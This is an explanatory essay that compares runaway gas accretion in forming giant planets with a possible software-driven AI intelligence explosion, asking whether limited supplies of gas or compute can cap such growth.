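# Runaway growth in giant planets and in AI: can a limited supply cap a sudden takeoff?

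## The two processes and the question they raise

Runaway growth is growth in which each gain makes the next one come sooner. Astronomers use the term for the phase in which a young giant planet, as Jupiter once was, takes on most of its gas. Some AI researchers expect a similar acceleration in their own field, because AI systems have begun to do the work of improving AI. The planet needs gas from its surroundings, and AI development needs computing power, data and the work of researchers. The question for both is whether a shortage of these supplies can cap the growth, and if so, whether it would do so early or only after enormous growth.

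### Disks, cores and envelopes

Planets form in a protoplanetary disk, the flattened disk of gas and dust around a young star. The disk is nearly all gas, and modellers usually start with a hundred parts of gas to one of dust. Armitage (2024), in *Planet formation theory*, puts the typical disk lifetime at around 3 million years but cautions that the ages of young stars are notoriously hard to determine. Individual disks last roughly 1 to 10 million years. Over that time the gas drifts onto the star or escapes in winds, so a giant planet has to gather its gas before the disk is gone.

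Disk masses are even less certain. Models commonly start with a disk between a thousandth and a tenth of the star's mass, a range that Armitage attributes more to convention than to solid data. For a star like the Sun, that is about 1 to 100 Jupiter masses.

Jupiter has 318 times the mass of the Earth, and most of this is hydrogen and helium. HyperPhysics' *Jupiter*, a page on a physics reference site, gives the planet a core of heavier elements of roughly 10 Earth masses, though models of Jupiter's interior leave that figure rather uncertain. In a forming giant planet, the core is the solid centre and the envelope is the hydrogen and helium bound around it. On these numbers, Jupiter's envelope has about thirty times the mass of its core, so explaining Jupiter mostly means explaining how a small core came to hold so much gas.

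In the standard account, dust grains clump together into larger and larger bodies, which collide to build the core. At about the mass of the Moon, the core can hold a thin atmosphere. This gas envelope grows slowly for a long time, because infalling debris heats it and the heat keeps it from contracting. *Giant Planet Formation by Core Accretion* (Mordasini, Alibert and colleagues, 2007) puts the critical core mass at 5 to 20 Earth masses. Above that mass, the heating no longer makes up for the energy that the envelope radiates away. The envelope contracts, more gas flows in, and every gain in mass shortens the time to the next doubling. This runaway gas accretion began only after about seven and a half million years in the classic calculation for Jupiter. Most giant planets probably stop growing without using up the disk, contrary to a common picture. A planet's gravity pushes gas away from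 its orbit (gap opening), and the disk disperses, usually with plenty of gas that the planet never captured.

"Running out" can mean exhausting a stock, the total amount of an input that exists, or reaching the limit of a supply rate, the amount that can arrive per unit of time. Gas in the disk of a Sun-like star typically flows onto the star at about a hundred-millionth of a solar mass a year, by Armitage's figures, though the rate varies more than tenfold between stars. At that rate, one Jupiter mass of gas flows past in around 100,000 years. A planet that depended on this flow could grow no faster than the flow allowed, even in a disk holding fifty Jupiter masses of gas.

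### What goes into an AI model

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. The computing power for this, or compute, comes from specialised chips. Training competes for these chips with running finished models and testing research ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a single large training run can take three months or more.

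The data used to be mainly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, developers now also let a model make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Another input is research labour, the work of designing algorithms, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Until recently, only people did this work. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which is why the idea of a feedback loop has become less speculative and closer to something one could measure.

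Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Better software raises it by cutting the compute needed to train a model to a certain level or to run one at that level. Chan and colleagues use an estimate in which software alone doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. If that held for a year, a training run that takes 1,000 chips today would then need about 160. A developer could also keep all 1,000 chips and train as though it had more than 6,000. Researchers call the combined effect of more compute and better software "effective compute".

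A planet must take in one Earth mass of material to gain one Earth mass, and that ratio never improves. In AI, software keeps improving, so the same chips can produce more capable models, and a fixed stock of chips does not by itself determine how capable the models can become. A fixed stock may still slow the search for better software, since experiments need chips too.

### Good's argument and the three loops

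The British statistician I. J. Good described a self-improving machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, he thought, people could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected this to bring an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

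The argument took its famous form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, these could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, but only if it was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. Many quotations omit this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

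In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise and found that it depends mostly on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without proportionality, self-improvement can continue forever and still not cause an explosion. For example, if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never gets past about 21%.

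Chalmers also observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stall for lack of resources such as energy, and that this one might too. He replies that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of smarter-than-human AI, and that such systems would probably find new ways to exploit energy. That is a reasonable answer about how much energy is available, but it leaves open how quickly anyone could deliver it. Good had considered a different limit, a ceiling on machine intelligence itself, and thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists.

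Neither version of the argument separates better programs from better or more numerous chips. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill do so in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and the separation matters a good deal for any question about supply. They distinguish three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, which yields better AI. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model, although some improvements to finished models take much less.
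- **Chip technology.** AI does the research of chip designers and of the firms that make chipmaking equipment, so that each chip computes more. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run the factories themselves, down to mining the raw materials. A new factory takes years.

Forethought expects automation to reach the loops in that order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. It also roughly estimates how far each could go before reaching physical limits, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute: about 12 for software, 6 for chip technology, and 5 for chip production using energy captured on Earth. The 12 for software consists of about 5 between an assumed human-level AI and the efficiency of human learning, plus a further 7 beyond the human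 brain, which Forethought acknowledges is very uncertain.

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI speeding up AI research, and it is software-driven if better software alone can sustain it. Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software-driven kind because a better model can be used for research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires manufacturing and construction. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much a given increase in research improves efficiency. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain acceleration, and about 90% that all three loops together could, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

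The software loop has to work with roughly the chips that already exist, while the other two loops enlarge the supply. A planet's growth can't create more disk gas, so a shortage that would permanently stop a planet's growth might only delay AI's. The delay could be long, though, if relieving the shortage requires a factory that takes years to build.

### Four shapes of growth

The comparison depends on a kind of growth that is faster than exponential, so "exponential" has its exact meaning here, not the loose sense of "fast". In linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. In exponential growth, it doubles in a fixed time. In runaway growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. S-shaped growth starts out like exponential growth, then slows and levels off below a ceiling.

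The table shows how many years a quantity that starts at 1 takes to reach various sizes under each rule.

| Size reached | Linear: gains 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Runaway: each doubling takes half as long as the last | S-shaped: doubles yearly at first, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.88 | 4.2 |
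| 32 | 31 | 5 | 1.94 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 | 1.97 | 7.5 |
| 128 | 127 | 7 | 1.98 | never |

The first three columns come from a single equation, dX/dt = kX^p. Here X is the size, dX/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. With p = 0 growth is linear, with p = 1 it is exponential, and with any p above 1 it runs away. The runaway column has p = 2, and it never gets to the end of the second year: the formula passes every finite number before then. Chalmers quotes a version of this from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.)

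Nothing physical can grow to infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that models of this type break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. A real runaway must therefore slow down eventually, and its full growth curve will look like an S with an unusually steep middle. The useful question is how far it gets before it slows. Growing from a core of 10 Earth masses to Jupiter's 318 takes only five doublings, while growth of twelve orders of magnitude in software would take about forty.

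The last column shows that, up to a size of 8, S-shaped growth runs barely a tenth of a year behind exponential growth. With the usual measurement errors, an observer who had watched those three doublings could not have told from the curve alone that a ceiling of 100 existed, and would have had to look at the supply to foresee the bend.

### What an analogy with planets is worth

Turing (1950) had already used critical mass as an analogy for thinking machines. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away if the pile is below a certain size, but in a larger pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds seemed subcritical to Turing, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it proved anything.

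Some analogies are more reliable than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes engineers who predict the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water flowing through pipes. The method works, within limits, because equations of the same form govern both. The philosopher Thomas Reid used a much weaker analogy in 1785, when he argued that other planets might well be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities are real, but they lend his conclusion very little support.

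The entry also gives terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes for sorting such cases. The positive analogy is what the two sides are known to share. Planets and AI both depend on an outside supply, and in both, size feeds back into growth, although the strength of that feedback in AI is disputed. The negative analogy is where they are known to differ. AI developers can get more out of each chip, order more chips, or decide to stop. The neutral analogy is everything not yet settled, including whether a shortage would end an AI takeoff.

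The comparison can suggest mechanisms to look for in AI, such as a threshold or growth that cuts off its own supply. It can also suggest an equation and show which quantities to measure, but their values have to come from studying AI. Gravity and heat loss set a planet's growth exponent, while the exponent for AI depends on how quickly good research ideas become harder to find. The fact that Jupiter stopped growing at 318 Earth masses is therefore not evidence about where AI would stop.

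## From slow growth to runaway in a forming planet

A young giant planet's growth slows for much of the long period before the runaway begins. But once its gas envelope is as heavy as its core, the planet adds most of its final mass within about half a million years. The weight of the gas causes this change.

### Eight million years in three phases

In *Formation of the Giant Planets by Concurrent Accretion of Solids and Gas* (1996), James Pollack and colleagues calculated a planet's intake of solids and its intake of gas together, whereas many earlier studies had assumed a rate for the solids. Their preferred model of Jupiter places a core 5.2 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, where one AU is the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The surrounding disk is about four times as dense as the "minimum-mass" disk, the least massive one that could have supplied the Solar System's planets.

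The core grows by sweeping up planetesimals, bodies of rock and ice a kilometre or more across. Its gravity bends their paths inward, so a heavier core catches more of them, and at first this growth is a runaway too. But a core on a fixed orbit can only reach the planetesimals in a ring around that orbit, called its feeding zone. In the Jupiter model, the core empties this zone in about half a million years. The planet's first runaway therefore ends because the local supply of solids runs out.

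In the slow phase that follows, which lasts until about 7.5 million years by the dates that Mordasini and colleagues give, the planet gains both gas and solids at low, nearly constant rates. Each gain in gas makes the planet heavier, which widens the feeding zone a little and brings a few more planetesimals within reach. The width of the zone grows with the cube root of the planet's total mass, so by the time the planet has equal masses of gas and solids, its core can have gathered about 1.4 times the solids it had when the zone first ran empty. In the Jupiter model, the core grows from about 11.5 Earth masses to about 16.

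At that point the envelope also has about 16 Earth masses, and the runaway begins. The model planet reaches Jupiter's mass at about 8 million years. A later calculation, in *Characterization of exoplanets from their formation I* (2012), assumes much less dust in the envelope and shows the runaway in more detail. The core and envelope have equal masses at 0.82 million years, when the planet has a total of about 33 Earth masses. By 0.96 million years it has almost reached its final mass of 317 Earth masses, so it gains about nine tenths of its mass in those 140,000 years.

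Core-building and the runaway are both short, so the slow phase determines how long the whole process takes, and its length depends strongly on the supply of solids. *Models of Giant Planet formation with migration and disc evolution* notes that cutting the density of Pollack's disk to 75% of its value increases the formation time from 8 million years to nearly 50 million, longer than any known disk lasts. Even 8 million years is long compared with the lifetime of a typical disk, about 3 million years, and for some years this "timescale problem" led researchers to look for another way that giant planets could form.

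Two changes to the model mostly removed the problem. The first was to let the planet move. *Giant Planet Formation, Evolution, and Internal Structure* (2013) compares a planet that stays at 5 AU with one that drifts inward from 8 AU to 5 AU, in disks of the same mass. The stationary planet's envelope took about 50 million years to match its core in mass. The drifting planet's took less than one million, because its core kept entering regions with fresh planetesimals and so skipped the slow phase. The second change was to calculate how dust grains clump together and sink inside the envelope. This gave far less dust than in interstellar space, so the gas lost its heat much faster. In *Grain opacity and the bulk composition of extrasolar planets. II* (2014), which uses calculated grains, the envelope matches the core in mass after 0.81 million years.

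The core mass at that moment was 16.4 Earth masses, almost the same as in Pollack's model, but the planet reached it about nine times sooner. *Formation and Evolution Simulations of Saturn, Including Composition Gradients and Helium Immiscibility* (2025) shows the same pattern for Saturn. The core had reached 16.2 Earth masses when the envelope grew as massive as the core, which nearly matches the older calculation, but this took 2.7 million years instead of 9.5 million. In these models, the solids in the feeding zone determine how heavy the core is when the runaway starts, and how fast the gas cools largely determines when it starts.

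A planet whose disk disappears during the slow phase never reaches runaway growth. Pollack and colleagues suggest that this happened to Uranus and Neptune, which have modest envelopes around large amounts of heavier material.

### Why an envelope has to cool before it can grow

A core in a young disk has far more gas around it than it can hold. The gas it has already captured, called its envelope, is hot, and its pressure keeps the rest out. For more gas to enter, the envelope must shrink, and it can only shrink as fast as it loses heat. Shrinking also releases gravitational energy, which adds more heat that the envelope must lose. Astronomers call this process Kelvin-Helmholtz contraction, after two nineteenth-century physicists who thought the Sun shone in the same way. Its duration is roughly the gravitational energy the envelope must lose divided by its luminosity, the energy it radiates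 per unit of time.

In *On the Minimum Core Mass for Giant Planet Formation at Wide Separations*, Piso and Youdin (2013) studied this contraction on its own by assuming that the core had stopped taking in solids. Their model envelope has two layers. In the deep interior, the gas churns and carries heat outward easily. In the outer layer, the gas doesn't churn, so heat has to escape as radiation, which dust grains keep absorbing. The boundary between the layers limits how fast the envelope can cool. As a young envelope gains mass, this boundary moves to higher pressure and the radiation has to pass through more dust, so the envelope's luminosity, the rate at which it loses heat, drops.

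According to *The End of Runaway* (Ginzburg and Chiang, 2019), while the envelope is much lighter than the core, its doubling time increases roughly as the square of its mass. An envelope of two Earth masses would take about four times as long to double as an envelope of one. In the growth equation dX/dt = kX^p, the exponent p is then about −1, and the mass increases only as the square root of time. Anyone who extrapolated from this stage would conclude that the planet's growth was stalling.

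Self-gravity, the pull of the gas on itself, reverses the trend. It compresses the envelope and raises the luminosity, and in Piso and Youdin's calculations it noticeably speeds up growth once the envelope has a tenth of the core's mass. When they left self-gravity out, their equations required a core of about 100 Earth masses at 10 AU to start a runaway within 3 million years, compared with fewer than 10 when they included it.

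Small envelopes grow quickly because heat escapes through them easily, and heavy ones grow quickly because their own weight squeezes them. Growth is slowest in between, where the two effects balance, and the planet spends most of its time there. For a core of 5 Earth masses, Piso and Youdin found the longest doubling times at envelope masses of about 1 to 3 Earth masses, somewhat before the envelope was as massive as the core.

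The density of the surrounding disk has little effect on how fast the planet grows at this stage. Piso and Youdin varied the disk pressure and found that higher values sped up growth only modestly, even though the disk supplies all the gas. Pressure rises so steeply with depth in the calm outer layer that a small shift in the boundary offsets a large change in disk pressure. Doubling the gas around a young planet would hardly speed up its growth, because the planet's capacity to take in gas is the limit.

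This picture assumes that gas stays in the envelope. Three-dimensional simulations give different results on how far this is true. In some, disk gas flows deep into the envelope and back out, bringing in heat and delaying the cooling. Armitage judges that the effect on Jupiter may be minimal, but that for a planet a tenth of an AU from its star, it could make the runaway take up to ten times as long to begin.

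### Two definitions of the critical core mass, and a deadline

The oldest definition of the critical core mass comes from models in which nothing changes with time. Solids fall onto the core at a steady rate, the heat of their impacts flows out through the envelope, and the modeller looks for an arrangement of the gas in which pressure balances gravity everywhere. Mizuno's calculations of 1980 are the classic example. Ikoma and Kobayashi (2025), in *Formation of Giant Planets*, give an approximate result for the mass of such an envelope:

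M_env ∝ M_core⁴ / (κL)

Here L is the luminosity and κ is the opacity, a measure of how strongly the gas and dust block radiation. At a given luminosity, a core twice as heavy holds sixteen times as much gas. Above a certain mass, known as Mizuno's critical core mass, the equations have no solution because the available heat cannot support the envelope's weight.

Bodenheimer and Pollack proposed another definition in 1986, after following an envelope's evolution over time. They used the core's mass when the core and envelope are equally massive, which astronomers now call the crossover mass. The two definitions usually give similar numbers, as Ikoma and Kobayashi note, but neither marks a sharp event. Static models leave out the heat that the contracting gas releases, so they cannot show what happens beyond the limit. In *The structure of gas-accreting protoplanets* (2013), Kanagawa and Fujimoto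 call the crossover mass an expedient and too ambiguous to predict when the runaway starts, because the inflow of gas rises continuously both before and after. Piso and Youdin also found no universal ratio of envelope to core mass at which growth takes off; the ratio is smaller far from the star than close to it.

*Minimum Core Masses for Giant Planet Formation with Realistic Equations of State* (Piso, Youdin and Murray-Clay, 2014) notes that if no solids are falling in, a core of any mass would become a giant planet given unlimited time. With a small core, cooling takes so long that the disk vanishes before runaway growth can begin. Most recent work uses "critical core mass" to mean the smallest core that can start runaway growth while the disk still exists.

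In Piso and Youdin's fit for a core at 5 AU, the time to runaway is about 500 million years divided by the core mass (in Earth masses) raised to the power 2.4. A core of 5 Earth masses takes about 10 million years, and a core of 10 takes about 2 million. The critical core mass is 8.5 Earth masses, because a core of that mass reaches runaway in 3 million years, the disk lifetime they assume. For a disk that lasted 10 million years, the same formula would give a critical mass of about 5 Earth masses.

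### What moves the threshold

Besides the disk's lifetime, dust opacity strongly affects the critical core mass. In Piso and Youdin's model, a tenfold cut in opacity lowers that mass by a factor of about 2.5 at 5 AU and about 3.5 at 100 AU. They call opacity a dominant uncertainty because infalling solids shed new dust while old grains clump together and sink, and no one can reliably predict the balance.

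Heat from infalling solids raises the threshold, and even a slow infall can matter. For a 5-Earth-mass core at 60 AU, Piso and Youdin estimate that enough solids to double the core in 400 million years, or about one Moon mass per million years, would stall the contraction. In Pollack's Jupiter model, turning off the solids entirely during gas accretion shortens the formation time from about 7.5 to 3 million years and lowers the crossover mass from 16 to 12 Earth masses.

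Because of this, a core can reach the threshold without growing much. *From Disks to Planets* (2012) describes how the critical core mass starts well above the core's actual mass while planetesimals are falling in. As they run out, the envelope cools and the critical mass falls until it matches the core's. Newer models often build the core from pebbles, small solids that drift inward through the disk. In these models, the core eventually disturbs the gas enough to hold back the pebbles that would otherwise reach it, which cuts off its heating. A formula that Armitage quotes puts this point at about 25 Earth masses for a typical disk, though it can be as low as 5 in a thin one.

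Location matters mainly because it affects temperature. Cold gas is easier for a planet to hold and its dust blocks less radiation, which more than makes up for cold objects radiating less. Piso and Youdin's critical core mass therefore falls from 8.5 Earth masses at 5 AU to 3.5 at 100 AU. In *Critical Protoplanetary Core Masses in Protoplanetary Disks*, Papaloizou and Terquem found that static critical masses are two to three times as large at 0.05 AU as at 5 AU if solids arrive at a fixed rate.

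The table collects thresholds under different assumptions. It mixes the definitions, as the literature does.

| Conditions | Core mass at the threshold (Earth masses) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope with no dust | 1–2 | Ikoma and Kobayashi |
| 100 AU, no infalling solids, dust grown to centimetre sizes | 5 | Piso and colleagues |
| 5 AU, otherwise the same | 8 | Piso and colleagues |
| 5 AU, no infalling solids, interstellar dust, simpler gas physics | 8.5 | Piso and Youdin |
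| Pollack's Jupiter, solids turned off during gas accretion | 12 | Piso and Youdin |
| Pollack's Jupiter, solids still falling | 16 | Piso and Youdin |
| One Earth mass of solids per million years, opacity about 1% of interstellar | 28 | Ikoma and Kobayashi |

The agreement between 8 and 8.5 at 5 AU is partly coincidence. A more realistic treatment of hydrogen, whose molecules absorb energy when they break up or begin to rotate, raised the threshold by a factor of two to four, and the larger dust grains lowered it again.

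The popular figure of 5 to 10 Earth masses comes from the middle of this range. Armitage takes it from the work of Piso and colleagues, for dust whose grain sizes reflect a balance between sticking and shattering. It is a minimum because it assumes that no solids are heating the envelope. The higher figures mostly describe cores that are still being heated, so the two sets don't really contradict each other. The figure of 28 comes from a rough formula in which the threshold varies as the 3/7 power of both opacity and solid inflow. Detailed calculations give a weaker dependence, with powers of 0.2 to 0.3, so ten times the inflow would raise the threshold by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Piso and Youdin cite static models by the astrophysicist Roman Rafikov in which less ordinary assumptions put the critical mass anywhere from 0.1 to 100 Earth masses.

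Some specialists still quote a typical range, and *Outstanding Questions in Giant Planet Theory* (2026) uses 5 to 15 Earth masses. Others would prefer not to use a standard value. *Beyond Pebble Isolation* (2026) argues that the traditional figure of about 10 Earth masses "should be abandoned", because the mass of the star, the planet's location, the supply of solids and the lifetime of the disk all affect when the runaway begins. The evidence above favours that view. Any given disk has a threshold, but its value depends as much on the disk as on the planet.

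### How steep the runaway is

Once the envelope outweighs the core, the core has little effect on growth and the growth law becomes simple. Ginzburg and Chiang derive this law from the energy the planet must lose and the rate at which it can radiate. Their argument has four steps, in which M is the planet's mass and R is its outer radius.

1. The radius out to which the planet can hold gas is proportional to its mass, so R ∝ M.
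2. The gravitational energy to be lost is about GM²/R, where G is the gravitational constant. With R ∝ M, this energy is proportional to M.
3. The gas density at the base of the calm outer layer scales as M/R³, or 1/M². A heavier planet is larger and has a thinner outer layer.
4. The luminosity is proportional to R divided by that density, which gives M × M² = M³.

Doubling the mass therefore doubles the energy to be lost but makes the planet eight times as luminous. The cooling time, energy divided by luminosity, falls to a quarter. With a disk temperature of 100 kelvin and a plausible amount of dust, Ginzburg and Chiang obtain

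t_cool ≈ 10,000 years × (M / M_J)⁻²

where M_J is the mass of Jupiter. If the planet adds its own mass in about one cooling time, its growth rate is M divided by t_cool:

dM/dt ≈ M³ / (10,000 years × M_J²)

The growth exponent p has risen from about −1 to 3. Solving the equation shows that the formula reaches infinite mass after half the current cooling time, or 5,000 years × (M_J/M)². That is about 1.3 million years for a planet of 20 Earth masses and about 50,000 years for one of 100 Earth masses.

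| Planet's mass (Earth masses) | Gas gained (Earth masses per million years) | Time left to blow-up (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 1,300,000 |
| 40 | 63 | 320,000 |
| 80 | 510 | 79,000 |
| 160 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 320 | 32,000 | 5,000 |

Each doubling uses up three quarters of the remaining time. The first doubling in the table takes about 950,000 years and the last about 15,000. It therefore hardly matters which exact moment one picks as the start of the runaway, and the disk's lifetime is a poor explanation for a planet's final mass. To stop this planet at 160 Earth masses instead of 320, the disk would have to vanish within one particular interval of 15,000 years out of several million.

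The figures are rough. Ginzburg and Chiang leave out numerical factors of order one, and the times are proportional to opacity, so halving the dust halves the time. The first row is the least certain because the law holds only for envelopes heavier than their cores, and a 20-Earth-mass planet may have only just reached that point. Setting the cooling time equal to a disk lifetime of 3 million years gives about 18 Earth masses, so Ginzburg and Chiang put the critical mass at 10 to 20. The low-dust simulation that grew from 33 to 317 Earth masses in 140,000 years is a partial check. The formula gives about 470,000 years for the same growth, roughly three times as long, though one would expect the simulation to be faster because it has less dust.

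Calculations that follow the envelope through time show that pressure and gravity stay almost exactly in balance during this rapid growth, and only the balance of heat is lost. Ikoma and Kobayashi compare the process to the contraction of a young star. Stevenson (1982) had instead described a core that "initiates hydrodynamic collapse" of the gas around it, meaning that pressure gives way and the gas falls freely. Such a collapse would be much faster. On Piso and Youdin's figures for a 10-Earth-mass planet at 10 AU, a sound wave would cross the radius of the envelope in about two years, so pressure has ample time to adjust during a contraction that takes thousands of years or more.

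The cooling law has no term for the supply of gas, so it gives only the rate at which the planet could take gas in, and that rate soon becomes unrealistic. At about 150 Earth masses, it equals the rate at which gas typically flows through the entire disk onto a Sun-like star, and at Jupiter's mass it is roughly ten times higher. A planet can grow faster than that flow allows for a while by drawing on gas already near its orbit. Eventually, though, the surrounding disk can't supply gas as fast as the contracting envelope could take it in, and growth is limited by the delivery of gas rather than by the planet's own cooling.

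## What stops a planet from growing

Most giant planets probably stop growing while plenty of gas remains in the disk. In their review *Planet Formation*, Helled and Morbidelli (2021) write that it is "still not understood what mechanism stops the gas accretion". The candidates are how fast gas can fall onto the planet, how fast the disk can deliver it, the gap the planet opens in the disk, and the dispersal of the disk.

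### The disk usually holds more than enough

Ginzburg and Chiang cite estimates that most disks hold 10 to 100 times Jupiter's mass in gas within a few hundred AU of the star. A planet cannot outgrow this supply, and few planets come near it. The estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Astronomers usually infer the amount of gas from the glow of the dust, assuming the same ratio of gas to dust as in the Sun's material. Because dust drifts inward over time, the outer disk should have more gas than that ratio implies.

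The exception is the minimum-mass disk, which is defined to have just enough gas to make one planet of Jupiter's mass, so a planet there could use up all the gas. Ginzburg and Chiang use this disk's density in their calculations but deliberately ignore the limit on its total gas, because they want to know whether anything else would stop the planet first.

The stock of gas can also grow, because clouds near a young star sometimes drop fresh material onto its disk long after the star has formed. *Late-infall-induced formation of giant planets, multigenerational planetesimals, and disk substructures* (Zhao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the Taurus star-forming region in which about a third of the disks showed signs of interaction with their surroundings. In the paper's simulations, a disk that starts with about 10 Jupiter masses of gas receives about 6 more within 50,000 years.

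### How fast gas can fall onto the planet

Late in the runaway, the envelope shrinks faster than gas can replace it. *Giant Planet Formation, Evolution, and Internal Structure* describes a planet at this stage as a compact ball, far smaller than the reach of its gravity, with gas from the disk falling onto it almost freely. The planet's growth then depends on how much gas falls in per year.

The simplest estimate of how fast a planet captures gas is the Bondi rate. A planet can capture gas out to the distance where its gravity overcomes the gas's thermal motion. This distance, the Bondi radius, is GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and c is the speed of sound in the gas. The area of a sphere with that radius increases as M², and gas crosses it at roughly the speed of sound, so the inflow is proportional to the gas density times M².

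Growth under an M² law is itself a runaway, since the growth exponent p is 2. The law is also a very loose limit if the planet has not disturbed the disk. By Ginzburg and Chiang's formula, a planet of Jupiter's mass at 10 AU could double its mass in about 45 years, whereas cooling alone would require about 10,000 years. The Bondi rate would become the tighter limit only above 200 Jupiter masses, well into the mass range of stars.

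Other calculations give a smaller inflow. *A Systematic Study of the Final Masses of Gas Giant Planets* (Tanigawa and Ikoma, 2007) uses a formula from two-dimensional simulations in which the inflow increases as the planet's mass to the power 4/3, because the gas swirls around the planet and has to lose energy in shocks before it can settle. In three-dimensional simulations, much of the gas that enters the planet's neighbourhood flows straight out again. These corrections change the speed of growth considerably, but they do not end the runaway, since an exponent of 4/3 is still above 1.

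The planet's heat also holds back some of the inflow. Gas releases energy when it hits the planet, and the radiation warms the gas behind it, making that gas harder to pull in. Bailey, Kratter and Youdin (2026) computed 64,000 model flows in *Radiating Bondi Flows II* to measure this effect, which earlier Bondi estimates had left out. For a planet of 50 Earth masses, the inflow was about 3% of the standard Bondi rate at 2 AU and 16% at 10 AU, with no reduction at 100 AU, where the gas is too thin to trap the radiation. When they added gaps to the inner disk, the typical reduction from heating shrank from a factor of 10–100 to about 10, because a gap also thins the gas. Gaps and heating therefore partly replace each other as limits on growth, rather than multiplying their effects.

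### How fast the disk can deliver it

Once the planet has consumed the gas near its orbit, it depends on gas flowing through the disk toward the star. Tanigawa and Ikoma treat this flow as a hard cap, so the planet grows at the local inflow rate or the disk's flow rate, whichever is lower. If the flow is steady, the growth exponent drops to 0 and the planet gains the same mass every year.

A planet can still become enormous when its growth rate is capped. Tanigawa and Ikoma model a fairly turbulent disk with about 13 Jupiter masses of gas. Between about 1 and 100 AU, the flow of gas through the disk limits how fast the planet grows, yet its final mass is roughly the mass of the whole disk. The common picture of a planet that uses up its disk would be right in this case, because all the gas eventually drifts past the planet's orbit and, in their model, the planet can intercept all of it.

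If the disk evaporates before it can drain, the planet instead captures about half the disk's mass multiplied by the ratio of the evaporation time to the drainage time. In Tanigawa and Ikoma's example, the gas evaporates in about 1 million years. If the turbulence were ten times weaker, the disk would take about 5 million years to drain instead of about half a million. Their formula would then give the planet little more than one Jupiter mass, even though the disk started with the same 13, because less of the gas would reach the planet before evaporating.

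### How a planet opens a gap

So far the planet has only taken gas in. Its gravity also pushes gas away, in a process with four steps:

1. The planet's gravity raises waves in the gas on neighbouring orbits, most strongly at a distance about equal to the thickness of the disk.
2. The waves travel away from the planet, steepen and break, and so transfer angular momentum to the gas there.
3. Gas outside the planet's orbit gains angular momentum and moves outward, while gas inside the orbit loses it and moves inward. A ring-shaped gap opens along the orbit.
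4. Turbulence in the disk acts as a kind of friction, or viscosity, that spreads gas back into the gap. The gap stops deepening when the returning gas balances the planet's push.

Astronomers used to think that only planets above a certain mass could open deep gaps in the disk. This threshold, called the thermal mass, is the mass at which a planet's gravitational reach equals the disk's thickness. In Ginzburg and Chiang's disk, it is about 1.6 Jupiter masses at 10 AU. Later work showed that even the weak waves made by smaller planets eventually steepen and break, so these planets can also open deep gaps if the disk is calm enough.

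A planet gathers gas at the Bondi rate, which is proportional to the gas density times the square of the planet's mass, M. In a moderately viscous disk, the density in the gap the planet opens falls as M⁻². The two factors cancel, so the planet grows at a constant rate however heavy it becomes.

In a calm disk the gap is deeper. Once the planet has thinned the gas nearby, it pushes mostly on gas farther away, which adds a second step to the gap. Each step contributes a factor of M⁻², so the density falls as M⁻⁴ and the growth rate as M⁻², which means a heavier planet grows more slowly than a lighter one. Such a gap also takes a very long time to settle, and in a calm enough disk it is still deepening when the disk disappears. Ginzburg and Chiang followed the gap through this unfinished stage, in which the time the planet needs to double its mass increases almost as M¹⁵.

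| Stage of growth | Gas density near the planet | Growth rate | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway limited by cooling | Hardly matters | M³ | 3 |
| Bondi inflow, no gap | Constant | M² | 2 |
| Settled gap, moderate viscosity | M⁻² | Constant | 0 |
| Settled gap, low viscosity | M⁻⁴ | M⁻² | −2 |
| Gap still deepening, low viscosity | M⁻⁴, and falling with time | About M⁻¹⁴ | About −14 |

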